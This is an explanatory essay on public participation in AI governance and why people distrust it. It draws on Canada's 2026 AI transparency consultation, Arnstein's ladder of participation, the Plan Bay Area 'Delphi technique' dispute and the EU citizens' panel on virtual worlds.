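# Public participation in AI governance: why people distrust it and what earns their trust

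## What public participation is and what makes it legitimate

Public participation in AI governance means asking people outside government and the AI industry what the rules for artificial intelligence should be. Governments and some AI companies do this. For example, from 23 July to 23 September 2026, Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), invited the public to answer an anonymous survey or email comments on how to make AI more transparent. *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), the ministry's invitation, listed five subjects that the government had picked, including the labelling of AI-generated content and the tracking of serious incidents. ISED promised a "What We Heard" report after it had reviewed the replies.

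People who open that survey will probably first want to know whether the government has already decided the outcome. In the discussion paper behind the survey, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, ISED officials wrote that Canada's national AI strategy commits the government to work on transparency but "does not predetermine the outcomes", and that even the need for further action was an open question. Respondents can't check that assurance while filling in the form, and they may remember the previous consultation. In October 2025 the government consulted on the strategy itself for 30 days and collected more than 11,300 responses, as well as reports from a task force of 28 experts. Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, called that consultation an "untrustworthy mystery box" in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*,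 objecting that its methods were exclusionary and unclear.

The convener is the body that calls a participatory process, sets its task and receives its result, here the ministry. The remit is the question participants are asked and the limits on what they may recommend. In the Canadian survey the remit was transparency, so respondents could argue for better labels or for none, but had no obvious place to argue that a certain kind of AI should not exist.

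### The main forms of public input

ISED's exercise was a written consultation, in which the convener publishes a document with questions and anyone may reply. Because respondents choose themselves, organisations with staff and a stake in the matter are far more visible than their numbers would suggest. OpenMedia (2026), a Canadian digital rights group, sent detailed recommendations. It welcomed the process but objected that a proposed regulator would sit inside a ministry whose main interest is promoting AI investment. The convener writes the questions, reads the replies and is usually free to disregard them. Consultations vary a lot in how much is still undecided. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, from November 2026, concerned a questionnaire for certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems. Respondents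 could improve the questionnaire, but the EU's AI Act already obliged those organisations to assess the effect on people's rights.

Open meetings draw whoever is free to attend, and officials usually control the discussion. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes one in New Haven, Connecticut, about a grant under Model Cities, a US federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein had been the programme's chief adviser on citizen participation. Two officials ran the meeting, with no residents on the stage. When the crowd complained that nobody had consulted it on the proposal, the officials called for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood, since few people would vote against such things.

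For a pollster's survey, unlike the questionnaire on ISED's website, the researcher picks the sample so that the percentages hold for the whole population within some margin of error. The researcher also picks the questions, and respondents don't need to know anything about the alternatives. Arnstein describes several surveys in which poor mothers asked above all for small playgrounds. Most of them answered without knowing their options, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if anyone had mentioned free health insurance. The convener can cite the resulting figures or ignore them.

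Online platforms let thousands of people write and rate short comments. Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan's vTaiwan programme uses, groups participants by opinion and shows where the groups agree. Because participants write many of the statements themselves, they have more control over the agenda than they would in a survey. That control does not guarantee influence over the decision. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways governments deal with citizens into informing, consulting, involving and co-creating, and finds that most civic technology is stuck in the less accountable modes.

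The last form is the mini-public, a small group that learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. Organisers usually choose members by lot, with adjustments so that age, sex, region and similar traits match the population. A citizens' assembly is a larger mini-public that meets over several days or weekends. Members write their own recommendations, but organisers settle much of the design beforehand. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for institutions that want to run an assembly, leaves the issue, budget, timeline and choice of whom to involve to the organiser. The recommendations normally go to a public body as advice. For instance, a panel of this kind finished its third and last session in November 2026, and its recommendations went to the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations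 on Democratic Resilience*.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes a trade-off between depth and breadth in public participation. Small groups can reason together but include few people, while referendums and mass consultations include many people who hardly exchange arguments. For example, the 11,300 Canadians who replied to a consultation in 2025 did not have to listen to one another.

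### Deserving trust and having it

A process has normative legitimacy if it deserves acceptance, judged by stated standards. It has perceived legitimacy if people regard it as fair and its result as acceptable. Weinberg's article includes both the theory that collective decisions draw their legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind them and the observation that a process will only feel legitimate if people can see how their input shaped the result. An outsider could assess the reasoning from a transcript, but finding out whether the process feels legitimate requires asking the people involved.

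A participation process can be legitimate and still be distrusted. Suppose a ministry draws a hundred residents by lot, lets them call their own witnesses and adopts most of what they recommend, but does so a year after a consultation that everyone remembers as a sham. The new process may meet any reasonable standard and still have nobody's trust. Something close to this happened in the Model Cities programme. Arnstein reported that residents had won a significant share of power in about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities, and that negotiations there took place amid suspicion and rancour because earlier rounds of supposed participation had enraged the residents.

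Arnstein's account of manipulation describes the opposite case. Officials ask a neighbourhood council to sign a proposal for a centre that will bring doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists together in one place. They do not mention that the centre, at $2 million a year, will only refer people to the same queues at the same agencies across town, or that the building contractor is the mayor's brother-in-law. The council members sign and proudly tell their neighbours that they took part. A satisfaction survey that week would have shown that they were very pleased. After the centre opens, they discover that the old agencies now turn away anyone without a referral slip from it. Arnstein called the episode almost typical of its time. This is now called citizenwashing, the use of a participatory process to make a policy look publicly supported when participants had no real chance to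 change it.

Participants' approval or distrust is therefore weak evidence of whether a process was sound or rigged. Social psychologists distinguish procedural fairness from outcome favourability. Procedural fairness depends on whether the people affected had a say and whether the decision-maker was neutral, consistent and open about the reasons. Outcome favourability is how far the decision matches what a person already wanted. Ordinary feedback mixes the two, since someone who wanted compulsory testing of AI models and got it will find it easy to call the consultation fair. Judgements of fairness are more informative when they come from people who did not get the outcome they wanted.

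### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein defined participation as a redistribution of power to people shut out of politics and the economy. She ranked programmes by how much control residents had over the result, using a ladder of eight rungs in three groups.

| Rung | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents govern a programme or institution, including its policy and management |
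| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto, over a particular plan |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise, or hold a few seats; officials judge whether the advice is acceptable |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions and give no assurance that these will count |
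| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell residents about a plan and provide no channel for a reply |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem and try to cure them |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials use residents' names and committee seats to advertise a plan |

An AI company's advisory council would belong at the bottom if its members appeared in publicity but saw each model only after release. So would an "AI literacy" campaign whose only purpose was to talk people out of their objections. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) gives user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as examples of the middle group. ISED's survey also belongs there, on the fourth rung. According to *The Right to AI* (2025), conventional AI practice rarely takes users beyond informing or consultation.

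*Going public* (2023), a study of participation in commercial AI labs, gives an example of the upper rungs: citizen-led boards that make decisions about datasets and the technologies built with them. Urban planning has older and more concrete cases. In New Haven, the meeting with the show of hands and a long history of similar ones led residents to demand control. Their neighbourhood corporation obtained eleven of the twenty-one seats on the programme's board and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant to hire its own planners, but the city council kept a final veto.

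Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. She wrote that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, and that in real life there might be 150 rungs. The ladder also leaves out expertise, which matters a good deal for AI. It counts any transfer of control from specialists to residents as a step up, which is easier to accept when deciding where to put a playground than when designing a test for dangerous capabilities. Arnstein did see a role for experts, and thought partnership worked best when residents could hire and fire their own technicians. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) revises the ladder to include knowledge. On its version, meaningful participation requires that people be informed, be able to consent and have agency.

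Arnstein's ladder also leaves out people who do not attend. Arnstein knew this and cited a federal staff study which found that participants in most Model Cities programmes came from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent was a poor guide to the views of the unemployed, the young or the very poor. If such a group gained full control, the programme would reach the top rung while most of the neighbourhood had no more say than before. The ladder also does not account for rights that no majority should override. Residents with complete control of a city's cameras would be on the top rung even if they voted to target one ethnic minority with face recognition.

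Critics in the 1960s also had practical objections. They argued that community control would cost more, break up public services and give opportunists an opening, and that it might leave residents in charge of an institution without enough money to run it. Arnstein acknowledged that these arguments had weight, but noted the advocates' reply that every other remedy had failed. A process on a higher rung is therefore not automatically better, and planning researchers have since measured the gap between the control people have and the control they want. The ladder is still useful for the narrower purpose of getting conveners who talk of sharing power to specify how much they will share.

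### What frontier AI rules decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Rules for it mostly concern disclosure, testing, release and liability, all of which are under debate in California. The state already has a disclosure law, Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish the frameworks they use to assess and manage risk, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois now have broadly similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute.

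Rules on testing determine who examines a model, at what stage, and whether the developer may refuse. A second Californian law provides for state-approved auditors, but Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that companies don't have to undergo an audit and that no law sets a standard a model must meet before release. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations, not yet law, that would change this. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing from training through deployment, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The agency that prepared the recommendations consulted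 four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

Liability rules determine who pays when a model causes harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators traded away liability provisions in Senate Bill 53 after the technology industry lobbied against them. ISED explained to Canadian respondents that liability also gives companies a strong reason not to report incidents, because a report creates a record that may expose them to lawsuits. Aviation regulators dealt with this by accepting confidential reports and shielding those who file them from most liability. An engineer cannot work out whether the public should accept the same bargain for AI, giving up some legal redress in exchange for better safety data.

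*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Research can narrow the uncertainty, but it can't determine how much risk people should bear in the meantime. Model developers have no special authority on that question, which is one reason to ask the public. Specialists also disagree about how to regulate AI. The AEI report defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, while California's governor now wants mandatory standards.

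*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues instead from the interests of AI companies and the governments in Washington and Beijing, which all fear falling behind if they slow down alone. Evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who apply the companies' own thresholds, cannot reassure a rival. The paper therefore proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

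One argument for public participation is that elected bodies do not represent everyone well. Arnstein made this argument in 1969 in response to Daniel Moynihan, who held that city councils represented their communities. She cited Adam Walinsky's description of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that had only one high school and had gone years without any urban renewal money. Barry and colleagues make a similar case about AI, arguing that periodic elections alone no longer guarantee inclusive or responsive government. These are good reasons to hear from more people, though any particular consultation may still fail to do so. Governments also consult the public to build confidence in AI. ISED stated openly that AI will deliver its benefits only if Canadians are confident that they can use it safely. A government with that aim benefits from participants' approval whether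 or not their answers change the rule.

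## How to test a charge that the result was fixed: the San Francisco Bay Area plan

American activists often accuse officials of using the "Delphi technique" when they believe the officials settled a question before putting it to the public. Between 2011 and 2013, critics made this accusation across dozens of public meetings about a regional plan for the San Francisco Bay Area. The dispute produced transcripts, polls, emails and court rulings, so an outsider can check much of what the critics alleged.

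### The Delphi method and the Delphi charge

Helmer and Dalkey developed the original Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s for forecasting and other complex problems. The organiser sends a questionnaire to experts who do not know who else is on the panel, sends them a summary of the answers, and asks again for several rounds, normally until the panel agrees. Because the experts never meet, they can reconsider without embarrassment, but they cannot argue with one another. In a variant called the policy Delphi, the organiser collects arguments for and against a policy rather than seeking agreement.

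The Delphi method can create agreement as well as find it. Ali (2005), in *Using the Delphi Technique to Search for Empirical Measures*, asked a panel of twelve planning scholars what makes up the power of a local planning agency. After three rounds, four still had not endorsed some of the proposed answers. Ali wrote to each of them, reported what the panel thought and asked whether they would change their position. All four did. Ali concluded that seeking consensus had pressured people to conform, and took majority votes from a second panel instead.

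Activists use the name for an alleged method of manipulating public meetings. Burns (2018), in *The Delphi Technique*, a column first published in 2002, described the method in detail and called it a Cold War psychological weapon. In this account, a likeable, officially neutral facilitator wins over the audience and makes likely opponents look foolish or extreme. The audience then splits into groups of seven or eight, each with its own facilitator. Participants write down their views, and the organisers compile the notes into a "consensus" they had agreed among themselves beforehand. Nobody can tell whether the summary includes their own note, so each dissenter goes home thinking everyone else was in favour. Burns advised readers to stay polite, write questions down in advance and bring friends, who should spread out through the room and keep asking the same thing in different words.

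Burns named no meeting at which this had happened and cited no documents. The column is good evidence of what activists believed, but not of what officials did. It also gets the RAND method nearly backwards, since a Delphi panel consists of anonymous experts who never meet in person. A Delphi panel does resemble the meetings Burns described in that somebody compiles the answers and the people who hold out may feel pressure to give in.

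### Plan Bay Area

California's Senate Bill 375 (2008) requires the state's 18 metropolitan areas to plan housing and transport together to cut greenhouse gas emissions from cars and light trucks. Two regional agencies, the Metropolitan Transportation Commission (MTC) and the Association of Bay Area Governments (ABAG), prepared the plan for the nine counties around San Francisco Bay. Most of their board members are mayors, councillors and county supervisors appointed by other local officials, so voters do not choose the boards directly. The agencies adopted Plan Bay Area in July 2013. According to MTC's press release announcing the vote, *Plan Bay Area Charts Course for Stronger Economy, Cleaner Air*, the plan allocated $292 billion of transport money through 2040. It aimed to put 80% of new housing in "priority development areas", city-nominated neighbourhoods near frequent public transport.

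*The Actions of Discontent* (Trapenberg Frick, 2014) examined the fight over the plan and a similar one in Atlanta. Trapenberg Frick, a planning scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 24 activists, advocates, planners and elected officials across the two regions, usually for one to two hours. The study also drew on direct observation of several heated Bay Area meetings, each attended by 100 to 350 people. The main opponents were property rights groups and local branches of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that rose to prominence after Barack Obama's election in 2008.

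The agencies discussed the plan at more than 250 public meetings, most of them routine. MTC and ABAG's *Public Outreach and Participation Program, Volume 1* (2013) categorizes 270 meetings, of which 159 were ordinary sessions of boards and advisory committees with the plan on the agenda. Another 39 were briefings for elected officials and local planners, 35 were community-hosted meetings or consultations with Native American tribes, and 37 were workshops and hearings for the general public.

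The trouble began at ten of those workshops in spring 2011, which drew about 790 people. MTC and ABAG's *Public Outreach and Participation Program, Volume 2* (2013) reports that in five of the nine counties the agencies co-hosted the workshops with Envision Bay Area, a group with a Knight Foundation grant to promote participation in the plan. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation led the group, and its other members included Greenbelt Alliance, an environmental advocacy organisation. Envision Bay Area had built an online simulation called YouChoose, and the agencies used a version of it at all ten workshops.

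Participants first used electronic keypads to rank 14 priorities that the designers had already programmed into the tool. They then chose whether to "export" some new homes beyond the nine counties, "even if it increases the number of new in-commuters", or keep all of them in the region so that people would live closer to their jobs. The question thus mentioned a drawback of the first option and a benefit of the second. Finally, they picked one of four patterns of growth: business as usual, the plans already in force, "more urban" or "most urban". A screen showed how each choice affected things like water use, open space and emissions.

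Trapenberg Frick judged that the tool appeared to steer people towards compact development near public transport. Supporters of the plan conceded in interviews that running the meetings with these partners had been a grave mistake. Opponents called the meetings a farce. Rosa Koire, one of the most prominent opponents, wrote that officials pretended to want people's input for a plan that was "already set up before you show up" (Koire, in *Refuting a Flyer*).

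Activists held training sessions and posted instructions online for defeating the Delphi technique. At the workshops they called out questions, challenged the population forecasts, demanded definitions of words like "equity" and "sustainability", and asked what right an unelected board had to plan their towns. Some opponents disliked these tactics and did not interrupt. Members of Occupy Redwood City, from the other end of the political spectrum, came to one meeting in solidarity because they too thought regional planning lacked accountability. In *Anyone for a game of Agenda 21?*, a newspaper article sympathetic to the plan, Seidman complained that the shouting had stopped people who wanted to learn about the plan from getting the facts.

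The agencies responded by tightening control of the meetings. Staff made an introductory video, partly so that opponents would have fewer live presentations to interrupt. Planners and elected officials rarely addressed the audience, and hired guards stood at the door. These measures may have been unavoidable, but opponents had complained all along that planners would not answer questions directly, and now fewer planners spoke. At the next round of workshops, in January 2012, participants moved between stations where they watched videos and voted on investments and policies. Commenting on a notice in the Pleasanton Weekly, a local newspaper, one reader asked why residents had no say in creating the options, and another wrote that every choice led to the same result.

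A few weeks later the directors of both agencies invited Koire and three other critics to an informal talk. Koire published the emails. Heather Gass of the East Bay Tea Party asked whether the public could attend and what the agenda would be. An official replied that the directors preferred to have no agenda, and that California's open-meetings law did not apply because no elected officials would be there. The directors may have wanted to hear from people the workshops had failed. But they were offering a closed meeting to people who already suspected them of making decisions in private, and Koire turned it down with contempt. A public meeting would have dealt with that suspicion, though it might have been disrupted too.

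By then neither side believed the other was acting in good faith. Opponents told Trapenberg Frick that the agencies were beholden to developers and to environmental and social justice groups, and that the plan would move wealth from property owners to the residents of affordable housing. They stressed that they were volunteers, whereas the advocacy groups on the other side sent paid staff. Supporters of the plan thought the disrupters were illegitimate and were acting for national Tea Party groups and the Koch brothers, wealthy conservative donors. They tended to call every opponent a Tea Partier, although many opponents belonged to no group. They were also dismayed that people who rejected planning outright would not suggest anything to negotiate over. Each side accused the other of fearmongering. There were exceptions, such as the planner who told Trapenberg Frick that "fifty percent of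 what they say is right".

### The United Nations theory

Some of the other fifty percent was false. Many opponents believed that the plan was part of Agenda 21, which they took to be a United Nations scheme for world government. Koire described the regional plan as a step towards "Global Government". As Seidman pointed out, Agenda 21 is a non-binding UN resolution from 1992. The Bay Area agencies were carrying out a Californian statute, which leaves cities and counties in charge of land use. The plan's $14 billion grant programme did reward cooperation by favouring projects in priority development areas, but no city had to rezone anything.

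Because of this theory, planners often ignored everything else its believers said. That was a mistake, since someone who is wrong about the United Nations can still be right about who co-hosted a workshop. Some activists seem to have realised that the theory was hurting them. They began to play it down in public, and Koire's website warned followers against a flyer full of exaggerations about the plan.

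### How the lawsuits ended

Four groups of plaintiffs sued the agencies between August and October 2013, and they wanted incompatible things. The Sierra Club and Communities for a Better Environment, two environmental groups, argued that the plan did too little for public transport and could push poor residents out of their neighbourhoods. They had some reason to be disappointed. Streetsblog SF's *Plan Bay Area Passes in a Room Full of Paranoid Conservative Activists* (2013) noted that the agencies had passed over a bolder "Equity, Environment and Jobs" alternative, and that vehicle emissions would grow by 9% overall while falling by 15% per person. The Building Industry Association of the Bay Area thought that the plan put too much housing into the priority areas. Bay Area Citizens, a group with Tea Party ties, argued that cleaner cars and fuels would meet the climate targets without dense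 housing. The Post Sustainability Institute, which Koire co-founded and ran, claimed that the plan violated constitutional property rights.

The agencies settled with the builders in March 2014 and with the environmentalists that June. Under the environmental settlement, according to One Bay Area's *Legal Settlements*, a page on the agencies' website, they agreed to publish their progress on housing in the priority areas and to explain how the plan accounts for pollution reductions. The builders obtained a new method for forecasting population and housing, which the agencies had to adopt at a public hearing. MTC's *Plan Bay Area Lawsuit Settled by Regional Agencies, Homebuilders' Trade Group* adds that the agencies would accept and disclose public comments on their key assumptions. Activists had been challenging the forecasts at public meetings since 2011, but the agencies agreed to a separate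 hearing on them only after a trade association sued.

Bay Area Citizens lost at trial in 2014 and on appeal in 2016. The Post Sustainability Institute lost at trial in 2015. On appeal, the court dismissed the case as moot in January 2019 because a new plan had replaced the old one in 2017. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Post Sustainability Institute v. Association of Bay Area Governments*, the judges had some sympathy for the argument that a plan which changes every four years is hard to challenge in time, but found that the plaintiffs had given them no good reason to rule anyway.

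These outcomes are weak evidence of whether the consultation was sincere. In the Bay Area Citizens case, the judges had to decide whether the agencies had read the climate law correctly and done an adequate environmental review. An agency could pass both tests even if nobody there had intended to act on what people said at its workshops.

### Five claims to check separately

The charge that a result was fixed combines at least five claims. Each needs its own evidence, and they can have different answers.

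| Claim | Where to look | Plan Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Officials had already decided | Laws, votes and internal papers from before the consultation | Supported for the goals, undecided for the plan itself |
| Options were missing | Choices that participants wanted and could not make | Supported |
| The organisers had a stake | Who hosted, who paid, who supplied the materials, and what they wanted | Supported |
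| Nobody recorded dissent | The published summary, compared with what people said in the room | Unsupported |
| Input changed nothing | Differences between drafts, and the reasons for them | Undecided |

**Officials had already decided.** Much was settled before the first workshop, and residents who came to one in spring 2011 could not reopen it. The California Court of Appeal's *Bay Area Citizens v. Association of Bay Area Governments* (2016) sets out the legal requirements. The region had to have a plan that identified room for its whole projected population. In September 2010 a state board ordered emission cuts of 7% per person by 2020 and 15% by 2035. The agencies had some influence over these cuts, since the figures matched the most they had told the board the region should attempt. In January 2011, after six months of talks with local governments and interest groups, the agencies adopted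 ten performance targets, two from state law and eight of their own.

The evidence on the plan itself is less clear. The boards approved a preferred scenario on 17 May 2012, after two rounds of workshops and a meeting with 71 public speakers (MTC and ABAG, *Public Outreach and Participation Program, Volume 3*, 2013). Almost a year later, they published the environmental comparison of that scenario with its alternatives. Staff had been working with the idea of priority development areas since 2010. Officials may have decided early and then defended their decision, but the same evidence also fits an ordinary planning process in which staff propose something and the boards come to agree. Telling the two apart would require seeing what board members and staff wrote to each other in 2010 and 2011.

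**Options were missing.** YouChoose let people vote for continued sprawl but not reject the growth forecasts or regional planning itself, and some attendees refused to take part because none of the choices expressed their opinion. Their view was common. In the agencies' own telephone poll of 1,610 residents in the winter of 2011–12, 51% wanted cities and counties to plan development themselves and 44% preferred a regional plan. In a 2013 poll of 2,516 residents, the figures were 53% and 44%. Yet 87% of respondents in the earlier poll and 84% in the later one called a plan of this type important. The agencies could not legally have offered "no regional plan", but they could have explained that more prominently.

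The range of options was wider by 2013. The environmental report compared five alternatives, including one with no plan and one with more affordable housing. Bay Area Citizens submitted another, which the agencies responded to but did not analyse. They said they had already studied a reasonable range and that the other alternatives included many of its elements. The court found the review sufficient.

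Whether the YouChoose tool changed people's answers is a separate question. Most workshop participants endorsed the two most urban growth patterns. But when fourteen non-profit groups surveyed more than 1,600 people in low-income communities and communities of colour, 49% chose the plans already in force and 42% chose either of the denser patterns. This gap doesn't show that the tool changed answers, because the survey reached different people and used a different format, and opponents who boycotted the exercise weren't counted in the workshop totals.

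**The organisers had a stake.** Greenbelt Alliance was an advocacy group, and its Marin representative publicly argued for the kind of housing the plan favoured. Its role in the workshops made a slanted question look deliberate when it might otherwise have passed for clumsy drafting, but it did not make the results false. The further allegation that the agencies served developers is harder to reconcile with the builders' lawsuit.

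**The agencies recorded dissent in some detail.** In their 2011 report, they stated that some participants thought the process biased towards "foregone policy and investment conclusions". In slides for the boards that June, they reported that some people found the materials biased in favour of growth, and they listed "None of the above" among the additional priorities from the workshops. MTC and ABAG's *Public Outreach and Participation Program, Volume 4* (2013) describes how the agencies posted hearing transcripts and more than 600 letters and emails online, where readers could sort the correspondence by county and type of writer. A dissenter in the Bay Area could easily find out that others agreed, the opposite of what Burns had described.

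Opponents had a better complaint about the information they received. In *Public Comment on Draft Plan Bay Area*, Singleton (2013) wrote on behalf of Bay Area Citizens that the group had requested data behind the draft plan on 13 March and got access only on 19 April. The comment period closed on 16 May.

One form of the charge is that public input changed nothing. Asked whether they really considered people's input, the agencies wrote "Absolutely" and explained that staff had analysed and summarised the comments and presented them to the boards (One Bay Area's *Is my input really considered by ABAG and MTC?*). This shows that the boards received a summary, but not whether it influenced them.

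The agencies revised their early growth forecasts after critics in Marin County and elsewhere called them much too high, and in June 2013 staff gave the boards a list of revisions to the distribution of housing and jobs. But the core of the plan changed little. In the draft of May 2012, the priority areas were to take 80% of new housing and 66% of new jobs. By the time the agencies defended the plan in court, those shares were 78% and 62%. The final environmental report contained only "relatively minor changes". Interviewees in both of the regions Trapenberg Frick studied thought the agencies could have been more explicit about how public comments had shaped their plans. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a given revision came from residents, city governments or better data.

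### Atlanta and "no Plan B"

Opponents in Atlanta made a similar accusation. The Transportation Leadership Coalition, a conservative group, warned that consensus-building workshops existed "to get public buy-in for predetermined outcomes". But Atlanta's residents, unlike the Bay Area's, had the final vote. In July 2012 they voted on a 1% sales tax that would have raised $8.5 billion over ten years for nearly 160 transport projects, with half the money going to public transit.

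The supporters, mostly business groups and elected officials, raised more than $6 million for their campaign, while Tea Party and property rights activists raised about $30,000 to oppose it. Supporters repeated that their list of projects was the only workable answer to the region's traffic and that there was "no Plan B". The Georgia chapter of the Sierra Club, which opposed the list, produced a 20-page critique with its own proposals, and just before the vote it issued a joint statement with Tea Party leaders. They recommended changing the existing fuel tax so that officials could spend the revenue more flexibly, and improving how the region governed its transit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, loosely joined the coalition because DeKalb County was to get a bus line instead of the rail service that residents had been promised years before and still expected.

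The tax lost, with 63% of the region's voters against it. "No Plan B" was probably not the main cause. Interviewees also blamed the weak economy and a vote in the middle of the summer holidays, and supporters believed the coalition had only widened the margin. But the slogan did make the supporters' case easy to attack, because a single credible alternative could contradict it. When the coalition presented one, supporters could only repeat the slogan.

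The coalition also bears on whether the Tea Party's procedural complaints were a pretext for blocking any plan at all, a cynical view that Trapenberg Frick acknowledged. The Sierra Club did not oppose public transit, yet it agreed with the activists that the projects would not relieve congestion. Transport scholars had made similar objections to funding such projects with sales taxes, which fall hardest on the poor. The Tea Party leaders, though part of an anti-tax movement, made a real concession in the joint statement by accepting the need for fuel taxes.

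Interviewees on both sides reported very little disruption at Atlanta's meetings. This may be because opponents there could wait and vote the measure down, whereas in the Bay Area appointed boards made the decision, and meetings were one of the few places where opponents could obstruct the plan. The study did not test this explanation, and the two regions differ in other ways, including their politics.

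### Advice to planners

Trapenberg Frick mainly advises planners to take these opponents' objections seriously, because people with very different politics may share them and join forces. One Atlanta interviewee, who thought cosmetic changes to the process would not be enough, suggested working with Tea Party representatives from the start. Trapenberg Frick also recommended that planners and critics together study how a plan would affect property rights, public services and long-term maintenance costs, including the worst case the critics imagine. Where people distrust the regional agency, local governments could carry out the study. Planners should also show specifically how public comments changed a plan.

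Bay Area planners also drew a more defensive lesson. One told Trapenberg Frick that large meetings no longer produced useful input, and the agencies were turning to focus groups, polls, open houses and work with community organisations. When the agencies consulted on a successor plan in late 2025, they held four webinars and three hearings that people could attend in person or remotely, according to MTC and ABAG's *Fall 2025 Engagement Comments*. Webinars are much harder to disrupt, but they also make it harder for people who distrust the organiser to find one another, as the Tea Party and Occupy did in Redwood City.

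Trapenberg Frick cautioned against generalising from the study. It sampled people chosen for their close involvement, so it leaves out residents who attended one workshop and went home satisfied, and the many who never heard of the plan. The research was also complete before any of the lawsuits had ended. The most important limit for the Delphi charge is that the evidence that YouChoose steered people comes from observation and interviews. The agencies could have measured the effect by giving half of the workshops a version with neutral wording and more options, and comparing the votes.

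## Setting the question and choosing the evidence

Before the first Bay Area workshop opened, the designers of YouChoose had decided which priorities people could rank. Organisers of a citizens' assembly can narrow the result in more ways, because members spend days learning about a subject before they recommend anything. The wording of the question can rule out some answers. Briefings and speakers can dwell on a technology's benefits and skip its drawbacks. Information that reaches participants after they have drafted their proposals changes little, and a panel that first meets after politicians have agreed a law cannot influence its contents.

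Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that all of this happened at two panels on technology, a European one on virtual worlds in 2023 and a Belgian one on AI in 2024. The two Brussels researchers attended every session of both. They took notes in the plenaries and in as many working groups as they could, interviewed organisers, talked with participants and facilitators, sorted the experts by type of employer and grouped the recommendations by theme. The organisers presented the panels as a voice for everyday citizens, but the researchers concluded that they served to build support for existing EU policies, and that those policies suited large technology companies. The conveners of both panels published long accounts, so readers can check much of this against them.

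### The European panel on virtual worlds

Virtual worlds are immersive three-dimensional environments in which people can meet, work, shop or play. To get citizens' advice for a strategy on them, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, invited 150 people, chosen by lot from all 27 member states, to three weekend sessions between February and April 2023. Two were in Brussels and one was online, on a virtual-reality platform. According to the Commission's *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), 140 people came to at least one session and 127 came to the last one. They produced 23 recommendations.

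The Commission asked which principles and actions should steer "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". Anyone who answered had to accept that virtual worlds would develop and could only discuss how. Petit and Oleart point out that this left no obvious place to ask whether Europe should want them. Excitement about the metaverse faded quickly, so some readers may think this was the question most worth asking.

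The Commission was not neutral about the answer. In September 2022 it had launched an industrial coalition for virtual and augmented reality. It had also decided that the panel would inform a "non-legislative initiative", a policy paper that creates no legal duties, although participants were free to ask for a law.

DG Connect, the department writing that paper, also helped run the panel. Its officials sat on the steering committee, helped write the note that set the remit and helped recruit the speakers. A committee of experts was supposed to keep the information balanced. The steering committee chose five outside members for it, and the European Commission lists a DG Connect head of unit as the sixth.

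The published list of speakers, excluding the welcoming speeches, includes eight Commission officials as experts, along with eight outsiders and the five independent committee members. The outsiders included people from the carmaker Renault, the consultancy Accenture, a citizens' rights organisation and a consortium of investigative journalists. No speaker came from a trade union, although work was one of the panel's twelve topics. The two speakers on the economy and jobs came from Renault and the Sharing Cities Alliance.

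During that session the organisers played a three-minute promotional film in which Renault celebrated its "industrial metaverse". Petit and Oleart report that nobody told participants how one-sided the film was or offered a critical view. Renault probably knows better than anyone how it uses the technology in its factories, but participants who watch a company's film about new factory equipment also need to hear from someone else, such as a person who works there.

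By their account, the written briefing had a similar slant. Its first example of a benefit was trying on clothes virtually while shopping online, listed before medicine and education. Speakers focused on how the technology is used and said little about who owns it, how it makes money or what it takes to build.

Participants also had to start imagining before they had learned much. On the second day they pictured the virtual worlds of 2050 and made collages of a utopia and a dystopia. Petit and Oleart say the recommendations grew out of these visions. Experts did not answer the working groups' questions until the third day, in a plenary they shared with an improvisational theatre troupe that gave comic answers to the same questions. The Commission defended the comedians as a more direct and emotional way to approach the subject.

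The European Commission counted more than 150 written questions over the three sessions. Experts answered 30 of them in writing between the first and second weekends and dealt with the rest in person. That is a better record than the event's staging suggests, but the process did not work for everyone. One participant asked for a definition of the metaverse on the last weekend, while the groups were finishing their recommendations.

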